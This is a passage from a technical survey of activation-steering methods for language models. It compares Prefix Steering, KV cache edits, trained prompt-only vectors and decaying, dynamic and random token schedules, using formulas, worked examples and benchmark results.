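In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied brief edits more generally. They observed that a prompt acts only through the beginning of the context but still shapes the whole answer, and asked whether an edit could do the same. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an existing steering vector at the last prompt token and optionally at the first few generated tokens, then stops. With a length of one, it edits only the last prompt token, and with a length of five, it also edits the first four generated tokens.

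Part of their answer is a theorem about a single attention head. Suppose someone adds one more token, p, to the end of a prompt whose last token is t. If a later token gives each position a positive weight a, the head outputs the weighted average of the values v:

output = (sum of a · v over all positions) / (sum of a over all positions)

An edit to t gives exactly the same output as adding p if the edited token takes over the role of both tokens:

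new weight = aₜ + aₚ

new value = (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

For example, let t have weight 3 and value 2, let p have weight 1 and value 10, and let the other tokens have a total weight of 6 and an average value of 1. With p in the prompt, the head outputs (3·2 + 1·10 + 6·1)/10 = 2.2. Without p, the edited t needs a weight of 3 + 1 = 4 and a value of (6 + 10)/4 = 4 to give the same output, (4·4 + 6·1)/10 = 2.2.

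One edit has to make both changes at once. Moving the state of t a quarter of the way towards the state of p gives the right value, but usually the wrong weight, so the edit needs a second part that corrects the weight without changing the value. The theorem therefore requires a direction in which t's state can move that changes how much attention the reading token gives t but leaves t's value the same. This condition is probably easy to meet, because a head's value vector normally has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so many directions leave the value unchanged and only one of them has to affect the attention.

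The theorem assumes that everything else stays fixed, including the state of the reading token, but in real generation the reading token changes at every step. Zhu and Zhu show that the same edit still matches the prompt token for any reading token that preserves both the ratio of p's weight to t's and the factor by which the edit multiplies t's weight. For other reading tokens, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from this set. Longer prompts and more edited positions add constraints, so editing many positions does not necessarily substitute for a prompt more reliably than editing one.

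They checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The errors in the model's actual attention outputs grew with distance from the matching set and tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or edited tokens. These results are useful support for the predictions because the model uses normalisation and information about word order, which the proof leaves out.

The theorem covers only a small part of what happens in a model. The same edit enters every head in a layer, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which an edit could match a prompt token in either head alone, but no single edit could match it in both. An edit also changes the inputs of all the layers above, which the proof holds fixed. And the proof compares the prompt and the edit on the same continuation, although they may lead the model to write different words. Zhu and Zhu state that they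 have not shown the two to be equivalent in free generation.

The matching edit also depends on the prompt and context, so a ready-made steering vector won't normally equal it. Zhu and Zhu describe the two as highly correlated in the main text, but in the appendix they report only positive similarity and partial alignment. The theorem makes it plausible that editing one token can have the same effect as an instruction, but experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice.

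### Trading positions for strength

If steering many tokens works, a stronger edit at one of them might work as well. Zhu and Zhu derive how strong it should be. Let λ be the strength used at every steered position, and β* the strength that replaces it at one chosen position:

β* = λ × (total attention weight on the steered positions) / (weight on the chosen position)

Suppose a reading token attends to three steered positions with weights of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and each edit has strength λ = 1. Together, the edits contribute 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.20 times the added value. A single edit at the first position would need a strength of 0.20/0.10 = 2 to contribute as much. At the second position it would need 3.3, and at the third, 5. If the weights were equal, a single edit would need a strength of λ times the number of positions.

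This approximation would be exact if the edit changed only values, but the edit also changes keys and therefore the attention weights. The bound on the error contains the term λ² + β², which is 5 if the edit moves to the first position and 26 if it moves to the third. The approximation is therefore safest at a position that already gets a lot of attention.

To test the formula, Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 tokens at λ = 0.1 with steering one token, again on OLMo 3 7B. If the attention weights were equal, the formula would give a strength of 12.8 for the single token. They calculated β* from the actual weights and tried a range of strengths around it. Of these, β* brought the head's output closest on average to its output when all 128 tokens were steered.

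The formula gives no single strength for a whole answer, because attention weights differ across heads and reading tokens, and the weights on words not yet written are unknown. It also counts only what arrives through attention, whereas constant steering also pushes the current token's own residual stream, which an edit at an earlier position does not directly replace. Zhu and Zhu add that the closest match may not be the most useful setting, because it may also reproduce the loss of capability that full steering causes. They therefore chose the strengths for their behavioural tests by trial.

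*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), an independent study, set a maximum edit strength for each set of positions by looking for the point at which the text became corrupted. For a Gemma model, the maximum was 50 when only the last prompt token was edited and 3 when all tokens were. For a Llama model, the maximums were 80 and 3. The models thus tolerated an edit about 17 to 27 times as strong at a single position as at all of them, which fits the idea that one strong edit can replace many weak ones.

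But the maximum for steering all output tokens was the same as for the last prompt token, 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama. Steering all prompt tokens lowered it to 5 in both models. The number of edited positions therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, and edits throughout the prompt seem particularly damaging. These maxima are rough, hand-picked values, so they are better evidence of a large difference than of an exact ratio.

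### Prefix Steering in practice

Zhu and Zhu tested the method on five tasks and four models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. In the safety task, the model should refuse harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. In the sentiment and politeness tasks, it should reply positively to negative texts and politely to impolite ones. The last two tasks use maths problems from MATH-500 but concern only the form of the final line, which should read "The answer is" followed by the answer. The answer should be in a LaTeX box, the usual way to mark a final result in typeset maths, in one task and in plain text in the other.

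For the first three tasks, the researchers computed difference-of-means vectors from 100 positive and 100 negative examples. For the formatting tasks, they compared the same 50 problems with and without the formatting instruction. They either added the vector, as is usual, or used COAST, which rotates the state to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the state's length. A judge model, given no information about the method, assessed whether each reply showed the target behaviour, counting empty or unintelligible replies as failures. The researchers measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in the first three tasks and by the share of correct maths answers in the other two.

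Edits at one or five tokens often kept most of the control of full steering and generally preserved more capability. In a more detailed comparison on OLMo 3 7B, extending the edit beyond a short prefix made the model only modestly safer and reduced accuracy further. Editing five tokens gave stronger control than editing one, but usually preserved less capability.

In some settings, full steering gave stronger control than steering only a short prefix, as did schedules that reduced the strength gradually or adapted it to the text. None of these consistently improved on the short prefix in both control and capability. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a prompt asking for a box fits that tendency, but a prompt asking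 for plain text has to overcome it. If they are right, steering is most useful when an instruction runs against a strong tendency.

These results also seem to conflict with an early finding by Turner and colleagues that editing the last prompt position reliably broke the syntax. They used a base model that was continuing a text. In a chat model, the last prompt position usually belongs to the fixed marker that opens the reply, so an edit there may be less likely to disrupt a half-finished sentence. The vectors also differ, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

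### The evidence from final answers

The safety task is a poor test of how far an edit can reach. In Zhu and Zhu's example, steering the last prompt token makes the model write "Sorry", and it then refuses to explain how to make a dangerous drug. As in the calculation above, that one word could account for the whole refusal. A positive or polite opening can likewise set the tone for the sentences after it.

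Final-answer formatting is harder to explain in this way. The edit ends before or just after the model starts reasoning, and the behaviour appears only in the last line. In between, the model solves a competition-style maths problem in up to 4,096 tokens. Most of a solution is needed whatever the format of the answer, so it isn't obvious how the opening would determine the ending. The judge counted the required line only if it stood alone at the very end, and ignored the same phrase within the reasoning. For plain-text answers, the model also had to depart from what seems to be its default format. That a brief edit worked here at all is the strongest evidence so far that its effects can last.

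The text written under steering could still carry the effect. A steered model might state at the start of its solution how it will present the answer, or write the whole solution in plainer notation, which would make a plain final line more likely. Reading the solutions for such signs, or removing them and letting the model finish, would help distinguish an effect carried by the text from one that persists in the cache.

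### Reasons for caution about the comparison

Zhu and Zhu's choice of steering strengths may have put full steering at a disadvantage. For additive edits, they tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the residual stream vectors. If full steering works best at 0.3, the nearest strengths they tried, 0.1 and 1, are too low and too high by a factor of about three. Fan and colleagues showed that the range of workable strengths can be narrow. It is probably narrower when an edit is repeated at every token than when it is made once. The trade-off curves for additive steering also rest on at most four strengths for each duration.

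The coarse grid is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of short edits, because they also generally did well with COAST, which uses angles from 10° to 90° in steps of 20° and has no tenfold jumps. A finer grid between 0.03 and 3 would easily settle this for additive steering.

The ranking of the methods might also depend on how the researchers chose the settings. On 50 tuning examples, they picked the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. A model that normally gets 50% of questions right could thus fall to 40% and still qualify. This rule favours strong control over preserving capability, and a user who could accept only a 2% loss might choose different settings for every method.

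Replies in the safety, sentiment and politeness tasks were limited to 512 tokens, enough for several paragraphs but much shorter than the conversations in which constant steering had problems. Only the formatting tasks allowed longer texts, and they need control only at the end. None of the tasks requires the model to behave in a certain way at several separate points, such as staying honest through ten questions or following a rule every time it uses a tool. In such a task, the effect of a brief edit would have to last through each change of subject. Zhu and Zhu name longer texts and control at multiple stages as the next things to test. The paper dates from 4 October 2026, so other groups have hardly had time to repeat the experiments.

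### Separating the cache from the words

Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments do not show whether the effect survives in the model's internal states or in the text it has written. A fairly simple experiment could separate the two. The researcher edits the last prompt token, lets the model write 20 words, and stops. A second run without the edit produces 20 unsteered words. The model then continues without steering from each combination of words and cache:

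| | Cache computed with the edit | Cache computed without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Steered words** | Ordinary Prefix Steering | Effect of the words alone |
| **Unsteered words** | Effect of the cache alone | No steering |

To combine steered words with a clean cache, the software feeds the prompt and the 20 steered words through the unedited model. To combine unsteered words with an edited cache, it edits the last prompt token as before but then feeds the model the 20 unsteered words. If the model refuses 90% of requests under ordinary Prefix Steering, 85% with the steered words alone, 15% with the edited cache alone and 10% with neither, the steered words account for nearly all of the increase in refusals.

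Restoring only the edited token's entries would not give a clean cache. *KVEraser* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to remove the influence of a passage the model has already processed. The passage affects every entry after it, so an exact solution has to recompute all of them. In the proposed experiment, this means recomputing the entries for at most the last prompt token and 20 words, which takes little compute.

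The two effects may not simply add. A model with an edited cache and unsteered words has to continue a text that it would probably not have written, and the words may cancel the cache's effect. The comparison is therefore worth repeating after 1, 5, 20 and 100 words, which should show when the words start to matter more than the cache, if they do.

Nobody appears to have published both halves of this test for a brief steering edit, but several experiments come close to one half. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tests the cache's effect alone. The researchers fixed the text of a first exchange and steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it computed the cache for that text. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept, and measured the probability of "yes" and "no". Because the text was the same with and without the injection, the model could detect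 the injection only through the cache. But this edit covered the entire first exchange and 22 of the model's 64 layers, far more than one token at one layer. The model also had to produce only a single word, so the result doesn't show how long the cache would influence a longer answer.

*MEMENTO* (2026) compared clean and original caches for the same words, though not in a steering experiment. It trains models to summarise each block of their reasoning and then continue from the summary without access to the block. The original cache entries for the summary were computed while the model could still read the block. When the researchers recomputed these entries from the same summary without the block, performance fell by 15 percentage points, so the original entries clearly carried information that the words did not contain. However, these models were trained to work from such summaries and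 may have learned to store more in the cache than an ordinary model would.

In a 30-turn experiment, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that using a clean cache instead of an edited one made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the edit persisting through the cache. But they steered every reply, which could easily hide a small contribution from the cache.

Together, these results show that a cache can carry information that the words don't, but not how much it carries after a one-token edit. For refusals, the words probably account for most of the lasting effect, because so much depends on the opening. The plain-answer task is less predictable, so it would be the better test. A researcher could let a steered model complete its reasoning, stop it just before the final line, and recompute the cache from the same text without the edit. If the model then goes back to boxing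 its answer, the cache was carrying the format, but if it still answers in plain text, the text of the reasoning was enough to preserve the format.

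## Editing the stored prompt once

KV cache steering changes a few of the prompt's stored keys and values once, before the model writes its answer. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues developed it in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* to make small models reason step by step without being instructed to.

### How the edit works

The method needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the target behaviour. Each prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new question. In the positive prompt the examples show reasoning, written by GPT-4o, and then the answer. In the negative prompt they show only the answer. The researchers used 100 to 400 pairs for each vector and proceeded as follows:

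1. They ran the model on both prompts of each pair and recorded the key and the value at the last token, in every layer.
2. They subtracted the negative recordings from the positive ones and averaged over the pairs. This gives every layer its own key vector Sᴷ and value vector Sⱽ.
3. They ran ordinary prefill on the user's prompt.
4. At one position, in every layer, they changed the stored entries, with separate strengths for keys and values:

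   K′ = K + cᴷSᴷ

   V′ = V + cⱽSⱽ

5. They let the model generate from the edited cache as usual.

The edited position is the last token of the marker that opens the model's reply, and the vectors come from the same position. Belitsky and colleagues found that using the same position for both worked best for most datasets.

With this choice, prefill produces the first word of the answer before the software can edit the stored entries. The researchers therefore append a neutral offset token, such as a line break, which the model processes after the edit, so even the first word depends on the edited entries.

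### What can still add up

Steering many layers at once through the residual stream is hard to tune because the edits interact. If the software edits layers 10 and 11, the second edit applies to a state that the first has already changed. Edits to stored keys and values avoid this problem because no layer processes those entries again. Changing the value stored at layer 10 doesn't change the one stored at layer 11, so every entry changes by exactly the intended amount.

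New tokens, however, do carry the effect upwards. A new token reads the edited entry at layer 10, adds the result to its own stream, and carries the sum to layer 11, where it reads another edited entry. Suppose a model has 30 layers, the edit adds 2 to each stored value, and attention gives the edited position a weight of 0.02. Each layer then adds 0.04, or 1.2 by the top, and the new token stores keys and values that reflect this push. Cache steering removes the direct push at every decoding step, but these indirect effects can still accumulate, so Belitsky and colleagues go too far when they write that it eliminates amplification.

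### Longer answers and modest gains

The researchers tested six models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA and PIQA (everyday physical knowledge). They compared cache steering with the prompt "Let's think step by step" and with contrastive activation addition applied at every generated token. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to no intervention, in percentage points, averaged here over the six models.

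| Test | Chain-of-thought prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| PIQA | +2.3 | +0.4 | +1.6 |

The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, where Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.32% to 79.27% with cache steering but scored 74.23% with activation steering. Cache steering improved accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which fell from 76.34% to 75.81%. When the models sampled words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, cache steering improved accuracy in only 14 of the 24 combinations. It also beat the five-word chain-of-thought prompt in only 13 of 24, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

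The edit had a much clearer effect on answer length. Averaged over the four tests, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 156 tokens per answer without intervention, 175 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 297 with cache steering. On GSM8K, answers hardly changed in length, and Phi-4-mini's shrank from 142 tokens to 137. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to reason through such problems in training. If so, they were already reasoning without the edit, and the flat GSM8K scores are weak evidence against it. A single edit by He and colleagues helped the same Llama model far more on GSM8K, but their prompt asked for only the answer.

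Longer answers weren't always better. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's answers grew from 19 tokens to 295, but its accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, gained more. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 40.4% to 45.0%, the same as with the chain-of-thought prompt. On part of the MATH benchmark, its score rose from 66.2% to 73.6%, whereas the prompt lowered it to 62.7%. The MATH result is the strongest evidence for cache steering over prompting, though it comes from one model and a subset of one test.

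The comparison with activation steering is less convincing. Cache steering did better in 19 of 24 combinations, but the researchers tried only three strengths for activation steering and computed its vectors from a fixed set of 200 pairs. For cache steering, they also tuned the number of pairs and the number of solved examples.

### Strength and style

Belitsky and colleagues describe cache steering as robust to the choice of strength. They varied the settings for Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, where the unsteered model scored 53.7%. Varying the key strength between 0 and 0.4 made little difference. As the value strength rose from 1 to 10, accuracy peaked at 55.0% at a strength of about 6 and fell below 52% above 8.

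The decline is gentle, but steering had provided little benefit to begin with. Using three solved examples per prompt instead of one lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 52.4%, which is more than the whole gain from steering. The test has 1,172 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and many of these differences could be due to chance.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors could transfer a particular style of reasoning. They computed one vector for each of five styles and tried each on 20 questions with the smallest model. The answers had the intended structure 95% of the time for both stepwise reasoning ("Step 1: ...") and causal chains, and 90% of the time for analogies. The rate was only 35% for stating a strategy and then carrying it out, and 15% for annotated deduction, which puts premises and inferences in square brackets.

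The annotated-deduction and strategy vectors failed in that they controlled the opening of an answer, but the model did not supply the rest. With the annotated-deduction vector, most answers opened with something in brackets, such as "[Farms] in Wyoming were", and then continued as ordinary prose. With the strategy vector, every answer began with "Strategy:", but about half repeated that word in a loop, which the researchers attribute to excessive strength. The loops show that even one edit to the cache can steer too strongly. The researchers suspect that annotated deduction was rare in the model's training data, which fits the earlier explanation that a brief edit can last by starting a pattern the model already tends to complete.

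### Ten milliseconds or fifteen

Belitsky and colleagues measured generation speed on one H100 GPU. When processing one request at a time, the model took about 10 milliseconds per token both without intervention and with cache steering, and about 15 milliseconds with activation steering. The gap was wider with 16 requests at once.

Steering adds too little arithmetic to explain the extra 5 milliseconds. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the operations. If the software has already multiplied the vector by its strength, steering one token takes n additions, where n is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The model itself needs roughly 24n² operations per layer, plus those for attention to earlier tokens. For Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, steering adds about 0.00003% to the computation for each token.

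Other direct measurements also found almost no slowdown. Herbster and colleagues timed Llama-3.3-70B at 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and attributed the differences under steering to measurement noise. An extra 5 milliseconds per token would have been an 8% slowdown. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two small diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, took 1.00 to 1.03 times as long to run with an added vector. The larger slowdown was about 0.6 milliseconds per step.

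Most of the reported gap therefore probably comes from the implementation. Belitsky and colleagues applied activation steering with a general-purpose Python library, and such software can take longer to interrupt the model each time than to do the addition itself. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that experiments that took several hours with common research tools took tens of minutes when steering ran inside vLLM, a fast serving engine. None of these measurements explains why the gap grew with 16 requests, and that test would be worth repeating with optimised code.

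A user's waiting time also depends on the length of the answer. Cache steering nearly doubles the length of the average answer from Llama-3.1-8B, so at 10 milliseconds per token, the answer would take about 3.0 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds without steering.

### Changing values and leaving keys alone

Nearly all the settings that Belitsky and colleagues selected had a key strength of zero, so most of their results come from editing values alone. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, offers a reason why keys are harder to edit.

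Many current models represent word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates each key, but not its value, through angles that depend on its position. Suppose the difference between two keys is (1, 0) before rotation. At a position that turns keys by 90 degrees, the cache holds this difference as (0, 1). Adding it to a key at an unrotated position would push that key at right angles to the intended direction. When Pustovit added differences to both keys and values at a strength of 1, only 27% of the outputs were coherent.

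Belitsky and colleagues' vectors probably have the same flaw, because their positive prompts contain reasoning and so end at later positions than the negative ones. Undoing the rotation before subtracting, then reapplying it for the target position, should remove the problem.

Pustovit then edited only values, using 30 pairs of code examples, each with one careful and one sloppy example, to encourage error handling and input checks. He scored the results from 0 to 9 on 15 coding tasks. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.60 to 1.93 at a strength of 2, and Llama-3.1-8B improved from 1.47 to 2.47 at a strength of 1.5. Editing only the middle third of the layers gave the full gain in Qwen and 80% of it in Llama, so editing every layer may be unnecessary.

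The maximum usable strength differed between the models. At a strength of 3, only 20% of Qwen's outputs were valid code, while 93% of Llama's were still valid at 5. A strength that is useful for one task can also be too high for another. When the same Qwen cache also held facts for answering questions, a strength of 2 cut accuracy from 72.5% to 40.5%. Strengths up to 0.7 did not affect accuracy, but they changed the style only slightly.

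Putting the code examples into the prompt as text worked better than the value edit, scoring 3.67 for Qwen and 3.80 for Llama. The value edit achieved about 43% of that improvement in both models. Such text can also be cached and reused. In Pustovit's tests with factual passages, a precomputed cache gave exactly the same outputs as the same text in the prompt on all 700 questions. A cached instruction or set of examples is therefore the natural alternative to a cache edit, although it takes up space in the context. The coding experiment was small, had one author, and used automatic pattern matching for scoring, so its exact ratios may not carry over to other behaviours.

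The argument about rotation applies to adding key vectors from other positions, but not to scaling a key, which changes its length and leaves its rotation intact. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), scaling cached keys consistently worked better than scaling cached values. Scaling a key changes how much attention its token gets, so the key may well be the better place to intervene when the aim is to make a model follow an instruction already in the prompt.

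### Training a vector for four prompt tokens

Cache steering uses averages of recorded activations, which are not optimised for a single edit. Bao and colleagues instead train a vector for this purpose. They apply this prompt-only steering vector to the residual stream at one layer, on a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. Because the edit includes the last prompt token, it affects the first output token directly and needs no offset token.

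The precursor is representation finetuning, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024. It also keeps the weights fixed and trains an edit for a few prompt tokens, but the edit depends on the state it meets. In its simplest form, with a single direction u of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h + u(w·h + b − u·h)

The term u·h measures how far the state h already lies along u, and w·h + b is a learned target. If u·h is 3 and the target is 5, the edit adds 2u. A steering vector, by contrast, adds the same amount whatever the state is.

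For each concept, Bao and colleagues used 72 instructions, paired with responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept. Training adjusts both the direction v and the strength α so that the edited model gives these responses a higher probability. Earlier methods searched for the strength after finding the direction, which takes hundreds of test answers for every vector.

Training the two together is delicate because only their product enters the model. One training step changes the product by

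Δ(αv) = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

Suppose the stream has n = 2,500 dimensions, each entry of v is about 0.02, and the strength α is 50, so each entry of their product is about 1. If a training step changed both v and α by 0.002, the change in v would shift the product by 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, but the change in α would shift it by only 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004. Training would hardly change the strength. With a step of 5 for α, both contributions are 0.1. Bao and colleagues derive a general rule that the initial value and step size should scale with √n for α and with 1/√n for v. They estimate that finding the remaining settings for a model took up to 768 extra training runs, which becomes worthwhile after about 55 vectors.

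They compared this edit on AxBench with vectors applied to every token, and trained both kinds in the same way. One version of the training teaches the model to imitate responses that contain the concept, and the other teaches it to prefer those responses over ones without it.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
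| Every token, imitation | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Four prompt tokens, imitation | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Every token, preference | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Four prompt tokens, preference | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Editing four prompt tokens scored higher than editing every token in all six comparisons. It also beat representation finetuning, which scored 0.701 and 0.777 on the two Gemma models, perhaps because a more flexible edit picks up accidental features of the 72 examples. An instruction still did better on the 9-billion-parameter model. Jin and colleagues reported higher scores on both Gemma models with a flow-based method that edits every token, so these results don't show that a one-time intervention beats every continuous one.

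The comparison is also weak because "every token" includes the whole prompt, and Bao and colleagues did not test a vector on generated tokens alone. In a smaller experiment, editing only the full prompt scored 0.54, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three models, while editing two tokens at each end scored 0.70, 0.92 and 1.16. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* likewise found that models tolerate only much weaker edits when the edit covers the whole prompt. Part of the advantage may therefore come from not editing the user's words, rather than from not editing the answer.

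Prompt-only vectors also preserved more ability, though the loss was still large. On a shortened GSM8K, the Qwen model solved 97% of problems unsteered and 93% with an instruction to include the concept. With imitation training, it solved 78% with the prompt-only vector and 7% with steering at every token. Halving the strength of the every-token vector raised the score to 82%. But when the user told the model to avoid the concept, the half-strength vector scored only 0.15 on AxBench's scale, against 0.71 for the prompt-only vector and 0.91 for full strength at every token. A prompt-only edit can thus withstand an opposing instruction fairly well, at least in short answers.

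The vectors for the two schedules point in different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). Training for the schedule probably explains much of the success. Bao and colleagues also tested KV cache steering on Qwen, where it scored 0.180, compared with 0.919 for a trained vector applied at every token. That test used one untuned strength and a smaller set of concepts, so it is only weak evidence that cache steering may not transfer from reasoning to arbitrary topics.

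### After the answer begins

Cache steering, value-only edits and prompt-only vectors such as Prefix Steering all fix the intervention before the model generates most of the answer. They don't then measure whether the behaviour is still present, strengthen the edit if its effect weakens, or reduce it if the text starts to loop. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* warns that vLLM sometimes recomputes cached entries without the steering, which would erase a one-time edit. Continuous intervention would still act on the next token.

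Researchers have done little to test whether the effect fades in long outputs. Under cache steering, the average answer length was at most about 450 tokens, and the AxBench answers ran to 128. The studies scored whole answers and did not compare their beginnings with their ends.

Long prompts provide a partial substitute. Bao and colleagues calculated the overall AxBench score for answers to maths problems that followed solved examples, using prompts of about 1,000 tokens. On the two Gemma models, the prompt-only vector from imitation training scored 0.36 and 0.49, below the 0.66 and 0.64 for steering at every token, and it expressed the concept much more weakly. On the larger Qwen model, it scored 1.04 against 0.75. The two methods expressed the concept about equally well there, but the prompt-only answers followed the instructions better. Four edited tokens among a thousand may get too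 little attention in a small model. A long answer would also dilute them, but it would contain steered words that help to sustain the behaviour.

Occasional edits can remain effective throughout long answers. *VERS* (2026) describes steering at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, or 3% to 5% of the tokens. Among the sixth to tenth paragraphs, 41.8% opened with doubt in unsteered answers and 0.4% in steered ones, and the effect did not fade towards the end. Making only the first edit and counting the doubtful openings paragraph by paragraph would show how soon, if at all, a single edit needs repeating.

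## Choosing which tokens to steer, and how strongly

Many schedules lie between a single edit and constant steering, and one formula covers nearly all of them:

h′ₜ = hₜ + mₜαₜv

This is the usual additive edit, with a separate gate mₜ and strength αₜ for each token t. The gate is 1 if the software edits the token and 0 otherwise. Constant steering keeps the gate at 1 and the strength fixed, whereas Prefix Steering switches the gate to 0 at or near the start of the answer. Researchers have also reduced the strength over the course of the answer, picked tokens at random, and edited only the tokens whose states seem off target.

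### Letting the strength fall

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a strength that starts high and then decays:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

The count t starts at zero with the first generated token, α is the starting strength, and ω and k set how quickly the strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. The first three tokens receive at least 88% of the total strength however long the answer is, so this schedule is close to steering only a short prefix.

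Xie steered Gemma 2 models with a single sparse autoencoder feature to make them reason through maths problems. On the 2-billion-parameter model, a constant strength of 600 made it write "Since Since Since", and a constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy but did worse than a decaying strength. On the 9-billion-parameter model, fast decay (k = 3 or 4) worked better than slow decay (k = 1 or 2).

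With decay, the larger model's score on GSM8K rose from 22.4% to 52.2%, counting an answer as right if the correct number appeared anywhere in the output. But adding the word "to" to the prompt instead raised it to 51.6%. The smaller model scored 18.9% with steering and 18.4% with the word "Since" added instead. The edit therefore seems to do little more than supply a good first word. Xie did not test an edit that stops after the first token, so the results don't show whether the weaker edits later in the schedule help. Zhu and Zhu compared decaying schedules with a short prefix and found no consistent benefit.

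Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style. Steering only the first generated token generally worked badly, except for safety and formality, which the model shows by default. In one example, a user asked in English for two types of desert biome, and the researchers steered the first token towards Italian. The model began with "Due", the Italian for "two". Once the steering stopped, it continued as if the word were English, writing "Due to the arid climate".

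Constant steering kept the answer in Italian, but at a strength of 4 it produced nonsense made of Italian words. Lowering the strength in equal steps, so that it reached zero at the end of the answer, kept the effect and gave more fluent text at the same starting strength. The best starting strength still varied between properties, so Scalena and colleagues calculated the strength during generation instead.

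### Setting the strength from the model's own predictions

Their method, Dynamic Activation Composition, works as follows for each new token:

1. The model predicts the next token twice from the same text, once without steering and once with a strength of 2.
2. The software keeps only the likeliest tokens from each prediction and rescales their probabilities.
3. It measures how much the two predictions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL = Σ p·ln(p/q), where p is a token's unsteered probability and q its steered one. Identical predictions give zero.
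4. It uses the result as the strength, up to a maximum of 2.

Suppose an unsteered model would choose an English word with probability 0.9 and an Italian one with 0.1, and steering swaps these probabilities. The divergence is 0.9·ln 9 − 0.1·ln 9 = 1.76, so the software sets the steering strength to 1.76. A few words later, the text is clearly Italian, and the probabilities of an English and an Italian word are 0.05 and 0.95 without steering and 0.02 and 0.98 with it. The divergence is now about 0.02, so steering nearly stops.

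Scalena and colleagues tested this on answers that had to combine one of the four languages with either unsafe content or informal style. In most cases, it gave the best trade-off between control and fluency. The steering strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens, and the language vector's strength faded once the model had written a few complete words in the new language. This fits the "Due" example, where a second Italian word would probably have been enough to keep the model writing in Italian.

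The method needs at least one extra pass through the model for every token, whereas a fixed schedule needs none. The divergence measures how much steering would change the next-word prediction, but not whether the change is good. If the vector accidentally encodes a preference for some topic, the method will steer hard wherever that preference affects the prediction. The experiments used a single model, so it is unclear how widely the early drop in strength occurs.

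### Steering tokens at random

A much simpler way to steer less is to decide at random, for each token, whether to add the vector. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, and called it stochastic token steering. The software adds the vector at the usual strength with probability p, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged.

In one task, the models continued toxic texts, and steering was meant to make the continuation less toxic. In two others, the models continued the first half of a neutral comment, and steering was meant to add fear or sadness. Automatic classifiers scored the continuations, which were at most 128 tokens long. The researchers built each steering vector from the ten sparse autoencoder features that best separated texts with the property from texts without it.

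They also added three safeguards, which rescale each edited state to its original length, limit its component along the vector, and penalise repeated words. In one test with Gemma, the safeguards reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30, so the results reflect gentler steering than the plain formula would produce.

On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering all of them. The emotion tasks needed more tokens, and steering about 70% of them kept over 75% of the gain. The difference between tasks was larger on Gemma, where steering 49% of the tokens gave 90% of the toxicity reduction from steering 87%, but only 43% of the gain in fear.

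The first edits therefore produce most of the reduction in toxicity, while in the fear task each additional edit adds about as much as the previous one, or more. Eshraghi and colleagues' conclusion that dense intervention is largely unnecessary holds for their toxicity task, but not for fear on Gemma.

### Scattered tokens or an opening window

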